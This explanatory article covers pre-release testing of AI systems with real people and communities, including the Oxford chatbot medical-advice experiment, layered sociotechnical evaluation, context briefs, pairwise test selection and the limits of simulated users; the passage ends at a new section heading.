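# Testing AI systems with people and communities before release

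## Why a model's test scores do not show how it will affect people

Testing an AI system with people and communities before release means finding out how it affects those who will use it, live alongside it or have to accept its judgements, while its developers can still change it or hold it back. Most AI testing instead gives the system a fixed set of questions and counts the correct answers. Developers need these scores, but they do not show what a worried person will type, how that person will interpret the reply, or what they will do next.

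A *model* is the trained program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. An *AI system* is the model together with its interface, its instructions, the data and tools it can access, and the organisation running it. For example, the help window on a bank's website is an AI system that includes the bank's rules about when to pass a customer to staff. A *model test* gives a model fixed inputs and scores its outputs, with no person taking part. For example, a developer might test a model on old driving-theory papers.

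*Interaction harm* arises from how people and a system act on each other, often over many exchanges. Someone anxious about her health may ask a chatbot for reassurance every night, receive it each time, and put off seeing a doctor, even though no single reply contains an error. A *community-level effect* is a change in a group, institution or place that can't be seen in any one user's experience. If most pupils in a school draft their essays with a chatbot, the teachers may stop setting essays. *Spillover* is an effect on people who don't use the system, such as the residents of a quiet street where a navigation app sends commuters. A model test doesn't include users or the people around them, so it can give at most indirect evidence of these effects.

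### The Oxford medical-advice experiment

The clearest evidence of the gap between test scores and effects on people comes from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, describes an experiment by Bean, Payne and colleagues, a team centred on the University of Oxford. They tested whether large language models (LLMs, the text-producing models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) help ordinary people work out what is wrong with them and where to go for care. People already ask ChatGPT more than 40 million healthcare questions a day, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

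Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios that might come up at home. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. The doctors revised each scenario until they all agreed on the best course of action, on a five-step scale: look after yourself, book a routine appointment with a general practitioner, get urgent primary care, go to an emergency department, or call an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not helped write the scenarios, then listed the conditions that might explain each one. Their combined lists served as the marking scheme.

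Between August and October 2024 the team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and assigned them at random to four groups. Three groups could chat with a model: OpenAI's GPT-4o (340 people), Meta's Llama 3 (343) or Cohere's Command R+ (314), which searches the internet before it replies. The 301 people in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge. Each person worked through at most two scenarios, and the team stopped at 600 answers per group. The team registered the design and analysis of the human experiment in advance, and added the tests of the models alone afterwards.

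Working alone and given the full text of a medical scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the best course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the best course of action in less than 44.2%.

Chatbot users did as well as the control group at choosing a course of action but worse at naming relevant conditions. The odds that a control participant named a relevant condition (the chance of doing so divided by the chance of not doing so) were 1.76 times the odds for a chatbot user, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.45 to 2.13. That works out to a success rate below 48% for the control group, so people without a chatbot also failed more often than not. Control participants were still 1.57 times as likely as chatbot users to name a dangerous "red flag" condition.

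The participants were paid £2.25 to play a part, and some of the fall from 94.9% may be due to lack of effort. But the control group was paid the same, so lack of effort does not easily explain how the two groups compared. It is harder to guess how the result carries over to people who are really ill. They would care more about the answer, but they would also be frightened and have no written case to work from.

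### Where the information went missing

The team kept the conversations, so it could check whether a relevant condition had come up before the participant answered. This let it distinguish information lost on its way from the participant to the model from information lost between the model's reply and the participant's decision.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | A relevant condition came up in the conversation | Relevant conditions per participant's final answer (95% interval) |
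|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| Control group | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

Each of the three models scores best in a different column. The differences are small enough that chance may account for some of them, but a buyer who chose the best model in the first column would have missed the best one in either of the others.

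Success fell from about 95% to about 69% when participants described the symptoms to the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each pairing of model and scenario, and found that the opening message gave only part of the relevant information in 16 of them. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant who left out the severity, location and frequency of the pain, which would probably have pointed the model to gallstones.

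Doctors take a patient's history to turn what the patient first says into a case description they can use. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between the two the "preformulation gap". It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the history alone matched the final one for 66 of them. Exam questions provide a finished case description, so they don't test whether a model can take a history.

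The models also made errors. Two participants used very similar words to describe the same sudden headache, a sign of bleeding around the brain, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. In another conversation, the model told someone in Britain to call part of a US phone number and then the Australian emergency line.

More was lost between the model's suggestions and the participants' final answers. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations but appeared in fewer than 34.5% of final answers. The model suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Choosing at random from the model's suggestions would have scored about 34%, so the participants' own judgement added very little. When asked to justify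 their choices, two participants seem to have relied on the AI's manner, with one saying that it "seemed pretty confident".

The same arithmetic applies outside medicine. Suppose a city introduces a chatbot to help residents claim benefits, and in a model test it names the right benefit in 95 of 100 written cases. Suppose that 1,000 residents with a valid claim then use it, 700 of them tell it enough for it to name the right benefit, and half of those 700 go on to claim, making 350 successful claims. If 450 of 1,000 similar residents would have succeeded with the old leaflet and telephone line, the chatbot has made residents worse off despite its 95% score. The city could not have predicted this from the score, which does not measure how many residents would give the chatbot enough information, how many would then claim, or how many would have succeeded without it.

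### Exam questions and simulated patients

Tests with people are slow and cost money, so a cheaper test that predicted their results would be useful. Bean and colleagues tried two candidates for such a test.

One was MedQA, a standard collection of medical licensing questions. The team used the 236 questions about the conditions in its scenarios. The models scored higher on these questions than the participants did in the experiment, but the two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about a scenario while the people using that model on the same scenario scored below 20%.

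The team also tested whether simulated patients could stand in for real ones. They gave an LLM the scenario, told it to act as the patient and consult one of the three models, and ran 300 such conversations. The simulated patients outperformed the real ones, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. Their results were also far more uniform. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action either every time or never. If the simulated results had tracked the real ones scenario by scenario, a line fitted through the two sets would have had a slope near 1. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the course of action and indistinguishable from zero for conditions. The test covered only one way of prompting one simulated patient, so it is weak evidence against simulation in general, and researchers have since examined the validity of simulators more closely.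 But it does show that simulated results can't be assumed to match those of real people.

### Do newer models change the result?

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ are old models by the standards of December 2026, so the finding may not hold for newer ones. No known study has repeated the experiment with human participants and 2026 models. The closest match in design is a trial at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan. Syfrah (2025), a website that republishes trial registrations, lists it as complete since July 2025, with an enrolment of 6,360 people. Participants guess at a diagnosis, consult either the Chinese model DeepSeek or an ordinary search engine, and then guess again. The trial has no known published results.

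Tests without users have appeared sooner than tests with them. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a test in which researchers gave it 60 clinician-written cases in 16 variations each. It recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. In some cases of a dangerous diabetes complication, it advised an appointment in a day or two. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) re-ran part of the test on several leading models. One condition kept the exam-like format, and another used messages like those a patient might write, with no instructions or multiple-choice answer. The measured failure rate depended on the format as well as the model, so a test score can change with how the tester asks, even before any real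 patients are involved.

Users may leave out fewer relevant details when they talk to newer models. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Star that current ChatGPT models are roughly six times more likely than the earlier version to ask a follow-up question.

Better questions from the model do not by themselves help someone who receives three suggestions and picks the wrong one. When the models of 2024 had the facts, they already named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, so a more capable model could improve on that by only about five percentage points. A model that offered a single correct suggestion and explained it well might close most of the gap, and current models may already do so, but this is a guess until someone tests it with people.

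In a University of Oxford announcement (2026), Adam Mahdi, who co-authored the experiment, compared this kind of testing to the clinical trials that new medicines must pass. The comparison is imperfect because a drug stays the same throughout its trial, whereas newer AI models may be released before a trial's results are published. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found that, across the medical literature on LLMs, the median randomised trial appeared 21 months after the release of the newest model it named. The median for preprints, which researchers post before peer review, was three months.

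Randomised trials were further behind than other designs because of what researchers chose to study, with 62% of the trials testing a model family that its developer had discontinued. The time trials take does not seem to explain the difference. Among studies of families still in development, randomised trials were no further behind than other designs, though this is only suggestive because the group included just 22 trials. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that the model can be replaced, which would also make repeating the Oxford experiment much cheaper.

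### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues made the general argument in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), before an experiment this clean supported it. They borrowed it from safety engineering. Engineers once judged a plant safe by checking each component for faults. That works poorly where people and software interact freely, because their interactions can cause accidents even when every component works as designed.

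The Google DeepMind team therefore divided evaluation into three layers, each covering more of the system's surroundings. *Capability* evaluation covers the model and its technical parts. *Human interaction* evaluation covers what happens to people when they use the system. *Systemic impact* evaluation covers the institutions, labour markets and natural environment around it. The team uses misinformation as an example. A capability test can measure how often a model produces false statements. Whether anyone believes them depends on who is reading and how clearly the product labels its output, so finding out requires a study of users. A study of individual users would not show whether public trust in shared news sources suffers, because that depends on factors such as the strength of a country's fact-checking institutions.

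Model tests belong to the capability layer, interaction harm to the human interaction layer, and community-level effects to the systemic layer. Spillover can appear in either the human interaction layer or the systemic layer. The layers blend into one another, and the team does not rank them or require a particular order. The team still sees capability tests as useful for early warning. For example, a model that performs badly in one language will probably serve that language's speakers badly.

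*Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) counted the safety evaluations for generative AI that the team could find. Of these, 85.6% assessed capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. The figures are now three years old and describe the field as it was then. They also ignore the size of each evaluation, so a set of multiple-choice questions counts the same as a long study of users.

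In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reviewed 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 sources published after release, most of them by outsiders. They scored each source on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. A topic scored 0 if the source did not mention it and 3 if the source gave enough detail for a reader to understand the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

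Part of that gap probably comes from the method. The team found outside evaluations by searching for work on these topics, while a developer's report could score zero on any topic it left out. The method does not explain the trend over time as easily. Developers' reporting on environmental cost dropped significantly after the third quarter of 2023, and reporting on bias also declined. The team also interviewed ten people from organisations that build models, one of whom said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

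The survey cannot show whether the 9.1% and the 5.3% have grown, because Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects on people and society, which they said depend on where and how someone deploys the model. They found thin reporting on matters that developers could largely examine without involving users. Reporting on the harder and more expensive tests is probably no better, but this is an inference, and nobody seems to have repeated the 2023 count.

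Bin Tareaf and colleagues mapped 11,628 papers on medical LLMs from January 2023 to June 2026 and found that 2.5% used a randomised, controlled or prospective design. That share had stopped rising by the last five quarters. Studies that do involve people often measure what they say they would do rather than what they do. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of research on health chatbots, found that the evidence on self-diagnosis rested largely on stated intentions. The Oxford participants' experience is also a reason to be cautious about stated intentions, because someone may intend to follow a chatbot's advice and still take away the wrong part of it.

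### The kinds of test, in order

Teams usually start with cheap, artificial tests and move on to slower, more realistic ones, so that they can find faults before the later tests expose anyone to them. They often have to go back a step when a later test reveals something new.

| Kind of test | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Model test: fixed inputs, no people | Whether the model has the knowledge or skill, and where it makes errors | What people will type, understand or do |
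| Simulation: language models play the users | Faults that emerge over a long conversation, at no risk to anyone | Whether real people behave like the simulated ones |
| Red teaming: people try to make the system fail, under agreed rules | That a particular failure is possible, including some that nobody had foreseen | How often it will happen in ordinary use |
| Controlled study: chance decides who uses the system and who uses an alternative | Whether the system leaves people better or worse off than the alternative, on the tasks in the study | Slow effects, and most effects on people outside the study |
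| Field trial: limited real use, with measurement and a way to stop | What happens with real stakes, real staff and real habits | Rare harms, and effects that appear only at full scale |
| Impact assessment with the affected community | Who else may bear a cost, how badly, and what the organisation will do about it | The measured size of an effect that has not happened yet |

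## Choosing the people, settings and harms to test

Before these tests, a team has to choose the participants, the settings and the harms to look for. These choices limit what it can learn. If a city recruits testers through its website, for example, it will learn little about residents who never go online.

CIRCLE (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) is a six-stage framework for evaluating AI in real settings. Its first stage produces a *context brief*, a written account of who will use a system, where, for what, and which harms the people concerned want tested. The second stage turns the brief into a test plan. The later stages cover running the tests, analysing the results, explaining them to the people who must act on them, and monitoring the system after release.

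### Writing a context brief

The brief starts by describing how people do the task today and where the AI system will enter it. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) uses the invented example of a publicly owned railway that wants software to rank applicants for control-room jobs, with a chatbot that hiring staff can ask about each candidate. Staff can formally accept, override or escalate a ranking, but the sample brief adds that they have many applications and little time, and have begun to trust the top-ranked names by default. Under those conditions, they may never properly read the application of a strong candidate ranked near the bottom.

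Habits like these rarely appear in official documents. Holmes and colleagues suggest using a language model to summarise policies, logs and job adverts, but they expect that a team will need to talk to staff to learn about time pressure and informal workarounds. They also warn that an organisation's documents are often incomplete or out of date.

Next, the team lists the people who will use the system and those who won't use it but will be affected by it. One way to find the second group is to follow an output through the organisation and ask who acts on it, who it is about, and who deals with the mistakes. At the railway, the second group includes the job applicants and the operations staff who will work with whoever is hired.

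The team then asks these people what worries them, through interviews, workshops or written exercises they can do in their own time. Keeping their wording helps. One concern in the railway example is "Is the tool shifting liability to our frontline workers?", which is much easier to investigate than the word "accountability".

Most concerns still need to be translated into something a tester could observe. In CIRCLE's classroom example, which is also invented, school leaders, teachers and local people worry about over-reliance on a chatbot. The evaluators first spell out the concern that teachers and pupils might leave decisions and judgements to the chatbot. In the second stage, they narrow this to changes in how teachers and pupils check content and how much they defer to the chatbot.

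The last step is to choose a measure. In the classroom, the evaluators could record how often a teacher checks chatbot-written quizzes against the required learning outcomes, and compare this with chat transcripts and pupils' results. A drop in checking could mean that the teacher has become less careful or that the quizzes have improved. Counting the faulty quizzes that reach pupils would help to show which.

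A finished brief also states which decision the tests should inform, what remains uncertain, and whether each concern can be studied on a computer alone or only by watching people use the system. Holmes and colleagues call for trials of the method in real organisations, and there seems to be no study yet of whether teams that write a brief catch more harm than teams that don't. The case for writing one is so far mostly common sense, because a team that hasn't written down its concerns will probably measure whatever is easiest.

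### The benefits chatbot

As a worked example, suppose the invented city's benefits chatbot tells residents which benefits they may be entitled to, helps them fill in the form, and sends it to city staff, who decide the claim. Residents can use the chatbot on their own phones, on library computers or on a tablet at the benefits office. The city hopes the chatbot will reduce calls to the telephone line.

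The users are residents who may have a claim. The system also affects people who don't use it, including relatives who interpret for users, volunteers at a local advice charity, benefits officers, and residents who still prefer to phone. The concerns below are invented examples of what the city's team might write down after talking to some of these people.

| Concern | What a tester could observe | Measure | Easier measure that would miss it |
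|---|---|---|---|
| Resident: "It'll tell people they can't claim when they can." | An eligible resident gives up after the chat | Share of eligible residents who submit a claim within 30 days | Share of chats that users rate as helpful |
| Older resident: "My daughter will end up doing it for me." | A relative types or interprets | Share of sessions with a helper, and the helper's time | Number of claims from older residents |
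| Charity volunteer: "We'll get everyone it confuses." | Residents bring in claims they began with the chatbot | Volunteer hours per week spent on those claims | Calls to the city's own telephone line |
| Benefits officer: "People will type things we have no business knowing." | A resident enters details that the claim doesn't require | Share of chats containing such details | Number of privacy complaints |

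### Finding harms that nobody has mentioned

The people a team consults mostly raise problems they have met or can easily picture. Teams can find others using, for example, structured workshops, records of past incidents, hazard analysis and lists drafted by a language model.

In eight workshops on chatbot companions, 45 people who work on AI or its effects came up with 244 distinct risks from scratch. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) compared these with lists from several language-model systems. Only 108 of the 244, or 44%, matched a risk on the models' lists. A team that relied on the models alone would have missed more than half of the risks people thought of, though some of those may never cause harm.

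Language models seem better at following a chain of consequences. In the Futures Wheel, a common exercise for this, participants write the new technology in the middle of a page, ask what would happen next, and repeat the question for each answer. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) ran the exercise with 42 experts, 42 laypeople and participants simulated by language models. It covered four products, ranging from a chatbot companion to an app for arranging one's own death. The models' risks concerned society at large more often than people's did; for one product, only 24% of the risks people listed were of this kind. Experts listed fewer risks, but other experts judged them more likely to happen. Laypeople raised more emotional concerns. These ratings record what experts expect, so they can't show which list would have predicted real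 harm.

Zhou and colleagues also gave 11 teams of young chatbot users a ready-made list before they began a Futures Wheel. Teams with a model-drafted list found an average of 21.1 risks, compared with 15.6 for teams with a list from the practitioners' workshops. Both groups averaged 5.2 immediate consequences, so the whole difference came from later consequences. Teams with the practitioners' list found slightly more privacy and security risks (1.5 per team, compared with 1.0). Every team started with a list, so the experiment can't show whether either list was better than none.

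How much AI helps also depends on the system being assessed. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) reports on ten workshops with 54 people, in which AI help improved the results for a chatbot companion but made little difference for a system that allocates donated kidneys. A city's benefit rules are also specialised and local, so the kidney result may be the better guide for the benefits chatbot. Govers and colleagues advise that AI should give only hints while people are producing their first ideas, which fits poorly with handing out a full list at the start. A sensible compromise is to have people write their own list before they see the model's, but neither team tested that order.

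Incident records add harms that have already happened. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared these records with the risks developers describe in the notes accompanying their models and those researchers list in academic frameworks. It used the 869 incidents then in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on news reports.

| Type of harm | Share of developers' risks | Share of researchers' risks | Share of recorded incidents |
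|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, including fraud | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human control over decisions | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15% of incidents. This is a reason to ask about fake copies of the city's website when testing the benefits chatbot, since they might never come up in a workshop about the chatbot's answers.

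The low incident figures for over-reliance and social harm are harder to interpret. The database reflects what people report more than what occurs, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), and its reports are almost all in English. Slow harms rarely produce an event a journalist can write about. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, gives dependency as an example of a slow harm. It also notes that no record contains a child's own account.

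Raw counts can also mislead, because some entries describe one person and others a large group. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the same database for chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 entries for 2025 and estimated that these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Social media posts can fill some gaps in news reports but introduce others. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which collects harms reported on Reddit, warns that the site's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated.

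Hazard analysis is a more systematic method that engineers use to search a design for possible accidents before any happen. In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), they ask how each part or step could fail, why, and with what result. In *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), they map who or what controls each part of the process and what information comes back, then look for instructions that would be dangerous if they were wrong, late or missing. STPA can find accidents in which no part fails. For example, the benefits chatbot might correctly tell a resident that it has sent her form, while an officer waits for a document that nobody has asked her for, and the deadline passes.

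Practitioners interviewed for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) thought the two methods were complementary but depended on the analyst understanding where the system would be used. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applied both to developing a text-to-image model. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI companies start with a narrow pilot and compare the hazards it finds with those from their existing methods. It estimates that someone already working in system safety could learn STPA in a few weeks.

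No known study has used all these methods on one system and then checked which harms occurred after release. The four comparisons that give numbers for people, models or expert lists share a co-author, Daniele Quercia of Nokia Bell Labs. The 244 workshop risks come from research by Govers and colleagues. The evidence supports using more than one method but is too limited to rank them.

### Choosing 24 settings out of 864

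After listing the harms, testers still have to decide where to look for them. The invented city's team thinks five conditions could change how the chatbot affects a resident.

| Condition | Values |
|---|---|
| Language | English, Polish, Urdu, Arabic, Somali, Romanian |
| Age | 18–29, 30–49, 50–66, 67 and over |
| Place of use | Own phone, library computer, tablet at the benefits office |
| Stakes | General question, loss of some income, risk of losing a home |
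| Aim | Find out what to claim, fill in a form, report a change, challenge a decision |

That makes 6 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 864 combinations. With ten residents in each, the city would need 8,640 people.

*Pairwise testing*, a method from software engineering, requires only that every pair of values appears together in at least one test case. One case might be a Somali speaker aged 70 on a library computer who is at risk of losing her home and wants to challenge a decision. That case covers ten of the 157 pairs, including Somali with the library and the library with challenging a decision. Six languages and four age groups make 24 pairs, and each case can contain only one of those, so the team needs at least 24 cases. If the team combines the values carefully, 24 cases are enough. With ten residents for each case, the city would need 240 people.

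The argument for testing only pairs of factors is that one or two factors cause most software failures, and progressively fewer failures need three or more, according to *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST. The guide also cites several studies in which covering every combination of four to six factors caught all the faults that exhaustive testing did. But *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) reports that, in industrial software with deliberately planted faults, pairwise tests caught 52% on average and four-way tests only 60%. Many of the remaining faults may have depended on something outside the list of conditions, such as timing.

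The city's list has the same weakness, since it omits disability and difficulty with reading. Combining its five conditions in different ways won't make up for one that is missing. People are also less predictable than software, so a few trouble-free sessions in one setting don't show that the setting is safe.

Even within the five conditions, 24 cases leave many combinations untested. Each pairing of language and age appears exactly once, so it is tested at only one level of stakes. The city would test only 24 of the 72 combinations of language, age and stakes. Across all five conditions there are 606 three-way combinations, and the 24 cases can cover at most 240. Covering them all would take at least 96 cases.

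Pairwise testing also doesn't account for how common or dangerous a combination is. *A Review of Pair-wise Testing* (2016) notes that the method doesn't weight input values, and warns against applying it blindly where an undetected fault could kill someone. If a team knows how three or more conditions could together cause serious harm, and the list doesn't include that combination, it should add the case by hand. Suppose the city's 24 cases leave out older Urdu speakers challenging a decision that could make them lose their home. A mistranslated legal term could make such a resident miss the appeal deadline, so the team should add this as a 25th case. It should also add any very common situation that the list leaves out.

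### How the choice goes wrong

The easiest people to recruit are often those least likely to be harmed. Most participants in the workshops on chatbot companions were aged 25 to 34, and all had degrees and used such chatbots. In the invented city, it would be a warning sign if every tester signed up online when half of all claims arrive by phone or on paper, or if nobody in the test needed help. Schwartz and colleagues recommend recruiting extra people who don't use AI and giving their answers more weight.

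A poor measure can be harder to notice because its numbers look respectable. Holmes and colleagues warn about "brittle proxies", stand-in measures that seem rigorous but drift from what they are supposed to represent. For instance, the city might count completed chats and see the number rise as the chatbot wrongly tells more residents that they have no claim. To check a measure, the team can go back to the person who raised the concern, describe a case in which the measure looks good, and ask whether she would be satisfied. If she can think of a way for the number to improve while her problem gets worse, the team needs a different measure.

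The people listing possible harms will miss some. Their list is probably too short if it would suit any chatbot equally well, mentions only users, or keeps growing with every new group the team talks to.

Comparing two lists of harms drawn up separately can give a rough estimate of how many harms are missing from both. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose the city's residents list 40 harms, its hazard analysts list 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The analysts have found 12 of the residents' 40, or 30%. If they have also found 30% of all harms, the total is about 100. The two lists contain 58 harms between them, so about 42 are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because harms that are easy to think of tend to end up on both lists.

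## Testing with simulated users and simulated groups

Testing the invented city's 25 cases with ten residents each would require 250 people. Before recruiting them, the team can try the same cases with *simulated users*, language models instructed to play the part of a person using the system. This costs little and puts nobody at risk. But simulated users often behave differently from real ones, as the simulated patients in the Oxford experiment did.

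### How a simulated-user test runs

For each case, the team writes a persona, a goal and the facts the person would know. For the 70-year-old Somali speaker on a library computer, the goal is to challenge the decision that threatens her home, and the facts come from the decision letter. The simulator writes an opening message, the chatbot replies, and the simulator reads the exchange so far and writes the next message. The conversation ends when the simulator signals that it has finished or when the conversation reaches a message limit. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) uses a limit of five user messages, which was enough for 91% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats with AI models.

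The team then scores the result. A program can check whether the right form reached a test copy of the city's database with the right details. A second language model can grade qualities that are harder for a program to check, such as whether an explanation was clear, but the team needs to check those grades too.

A model's replies vary from run to run, so the team repeats each case. It should also use more than one model as the simulator. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the same customer-service agent (an AI system that can take actions, such as changing an order) and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. Running each of 25 cases ten times with each of three simulator models would give the city 750 conversations to study.

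It could repeat all 750 after every change to the chatbot. Simulation works well for comparing versions, because an overly helpful simulator makes both look better than they are. The comparison can still mislead if the simulated conversations never use the feature that has improved. For example, a chatbot that asks better questions will perform no better if the simulator's earlier messages already contain the answers. Simulation also lets the team test cases that it couldn't ethically stage with residents, such as someone who says she will harm herself if her payments stop.

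### Two comparisons with real people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on τ-bench, a standard set of 165 customer-service tasks such as changing a flight or returning an order. The researchers recruited people online to play customers, and those people dealt with the same agent as the simulators. Three separate batches of participants covered every task, which let the researchers measure how much people differ from one another.

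The team combined six scores into an index from 0 to 100. Four compare behaviour: communication style, the amount of information per message, ways of seeking clarification, and reactions to errors. The other two compare how users rated the agent and how often it succeeded. The best simulator, built on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better simulators, except among OpenAI's GPT models.

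An overall score can hide that a simulator resembles some people better than others. Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The American participants were either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. Most groups had about 40 people. Each participant attempted four of 18 shopping tasks, again with one fixed agent.

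The agent succeeded in 50.6% of the Standard American English speakers' tasks and 39.4% of the African American Vernacular English speakers' tasks. The difference remained after the team adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. Success rates for young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43.5% and 46.2%, and chance could explain the differences between countries.

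### Calibration error

To measure how well simulated results predict real ones, both teams used *calibration error*. They sorted tasks into groups, usually by difficulty, and compared the two success rates within each group. In Seshadri and colleagues' version:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the success rate with people in group i, sᵢ is the success rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is group i's share of all human sessions. The vertical bars make each gap positive, whichever rate is higher, and Σ adds up the weighted gaps.

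Suppose 100 residents try the city's chatbot, and simulated users attempt the same tasks. All the figures are invented.

| Task | Residents | Success with residents | Success with simulated users | Gap (points) | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find out what to claim | 40 | 90% | 80% | 10 | 4 |
| Fill in a form | 30 | 70% | 90% | 20 | 6 |
| Report a change | 20 | 75% | 70% | 5 | 1 |
| Challenge a decision | 10 | 30% | 60% | 30 | 3 |
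| All tasks | 100 | 75% | 79% | | **14** |

The overall success rates differ by only four points because the simulator underestimates success on some tasks and overestimates it on others. The calibration error is 14 points. The most worrying gap is in challenging a decision, where simulated users succeed twice as often as residents, but it adds only three points to the calibration error because so few residents tried it. The team should therefore check the results for each task.

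A perfect simulator would not score zero either, because the success rates for residents come from small samples, and random gaps add to the error in whichever direction they fall. Chance alone would produce an error of about six points with the numbers in this table. Zhou and colleagues found an error of 8.1 points between batches of people, using five bands of difficulty. Their best simulator on this measure, GPT-4o, had an error of 9.6 points, so it predicted outcomes almost as well as another batch of people would have. But it scored only 31.5 out of 100 for communication style, compared with 87.4 for people.

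The results by dialect show the same problem with averages. Seshadri and colleagues chose three tasks at each of six levels of simulated success, from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50%. Standard American English speakers averaged 50.6%, within a point of the simulated average, but the calibration error was 11.7 points. For African American Vernacular English speakers, the error was 20.3 points.

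Part of that error probably comes from how the team sorted the tasks. It used the same five simulated runs to assign each task to a level and to calculate the simulated success rate. An agent that completes a task one time in five has about a one-in-three chance of failing all five runs, so some tasks at the 0% level were probably easier than they looked. With American participants, the agent completed 30.8% of the tasks at that level. The sorting can't explain the difference between the dialects, though, because the team compared both groups with the same simulated results.

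### Why cooperative simulators hide failures

Simulated customers tend to be polite, patient and well organised. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, 15.3% of people's messages were polite and 29.0% were short, compared with 49.0% and 1.0% of GPT-4o's. Simulators also give more information at the start than people do. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026), people's first messages covered 56% of what they wanted from a conversation, while those of general-purpose models told to act as users covered 70–77%.

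Simulated users make the task easier when they volunteer details that a real person might leave out. A real resident might type "they stopped my money", leaving the chatbot to find out which payment, when it stopped and whether there was a letter. A simulator might open with the name of the benefit, the date of the decision and a request to appeal. Because the simulator has already given the date, the test can't show whether the chatbot would have asked for it, or that a resident would have missed the deadline. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

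The failures that appear in simulation may also lead developers to fix the wrong problems. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. With simulated users, they blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures and the user for 40.0%. With people, they blamed the agent alone for 24.5% and the user for 62.2%. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would work on the agent's accuracy and might never learn how often people misread an instruction or left something out. Blaming the user is partly a matter of judgement, since a good service should cope with ordinary misunderstandings.

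Simulated users also judge the experience poorly. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than people did, by 55% of the length of the scale. Automatic scoring also had problems. Participants considered 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures to be successful. Some participants may have been wrong, because a customer can't see the company's database, but a disagreement this large is a reason to read the transcripts before trusting either judgment.

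### Simulators trained on real conversations

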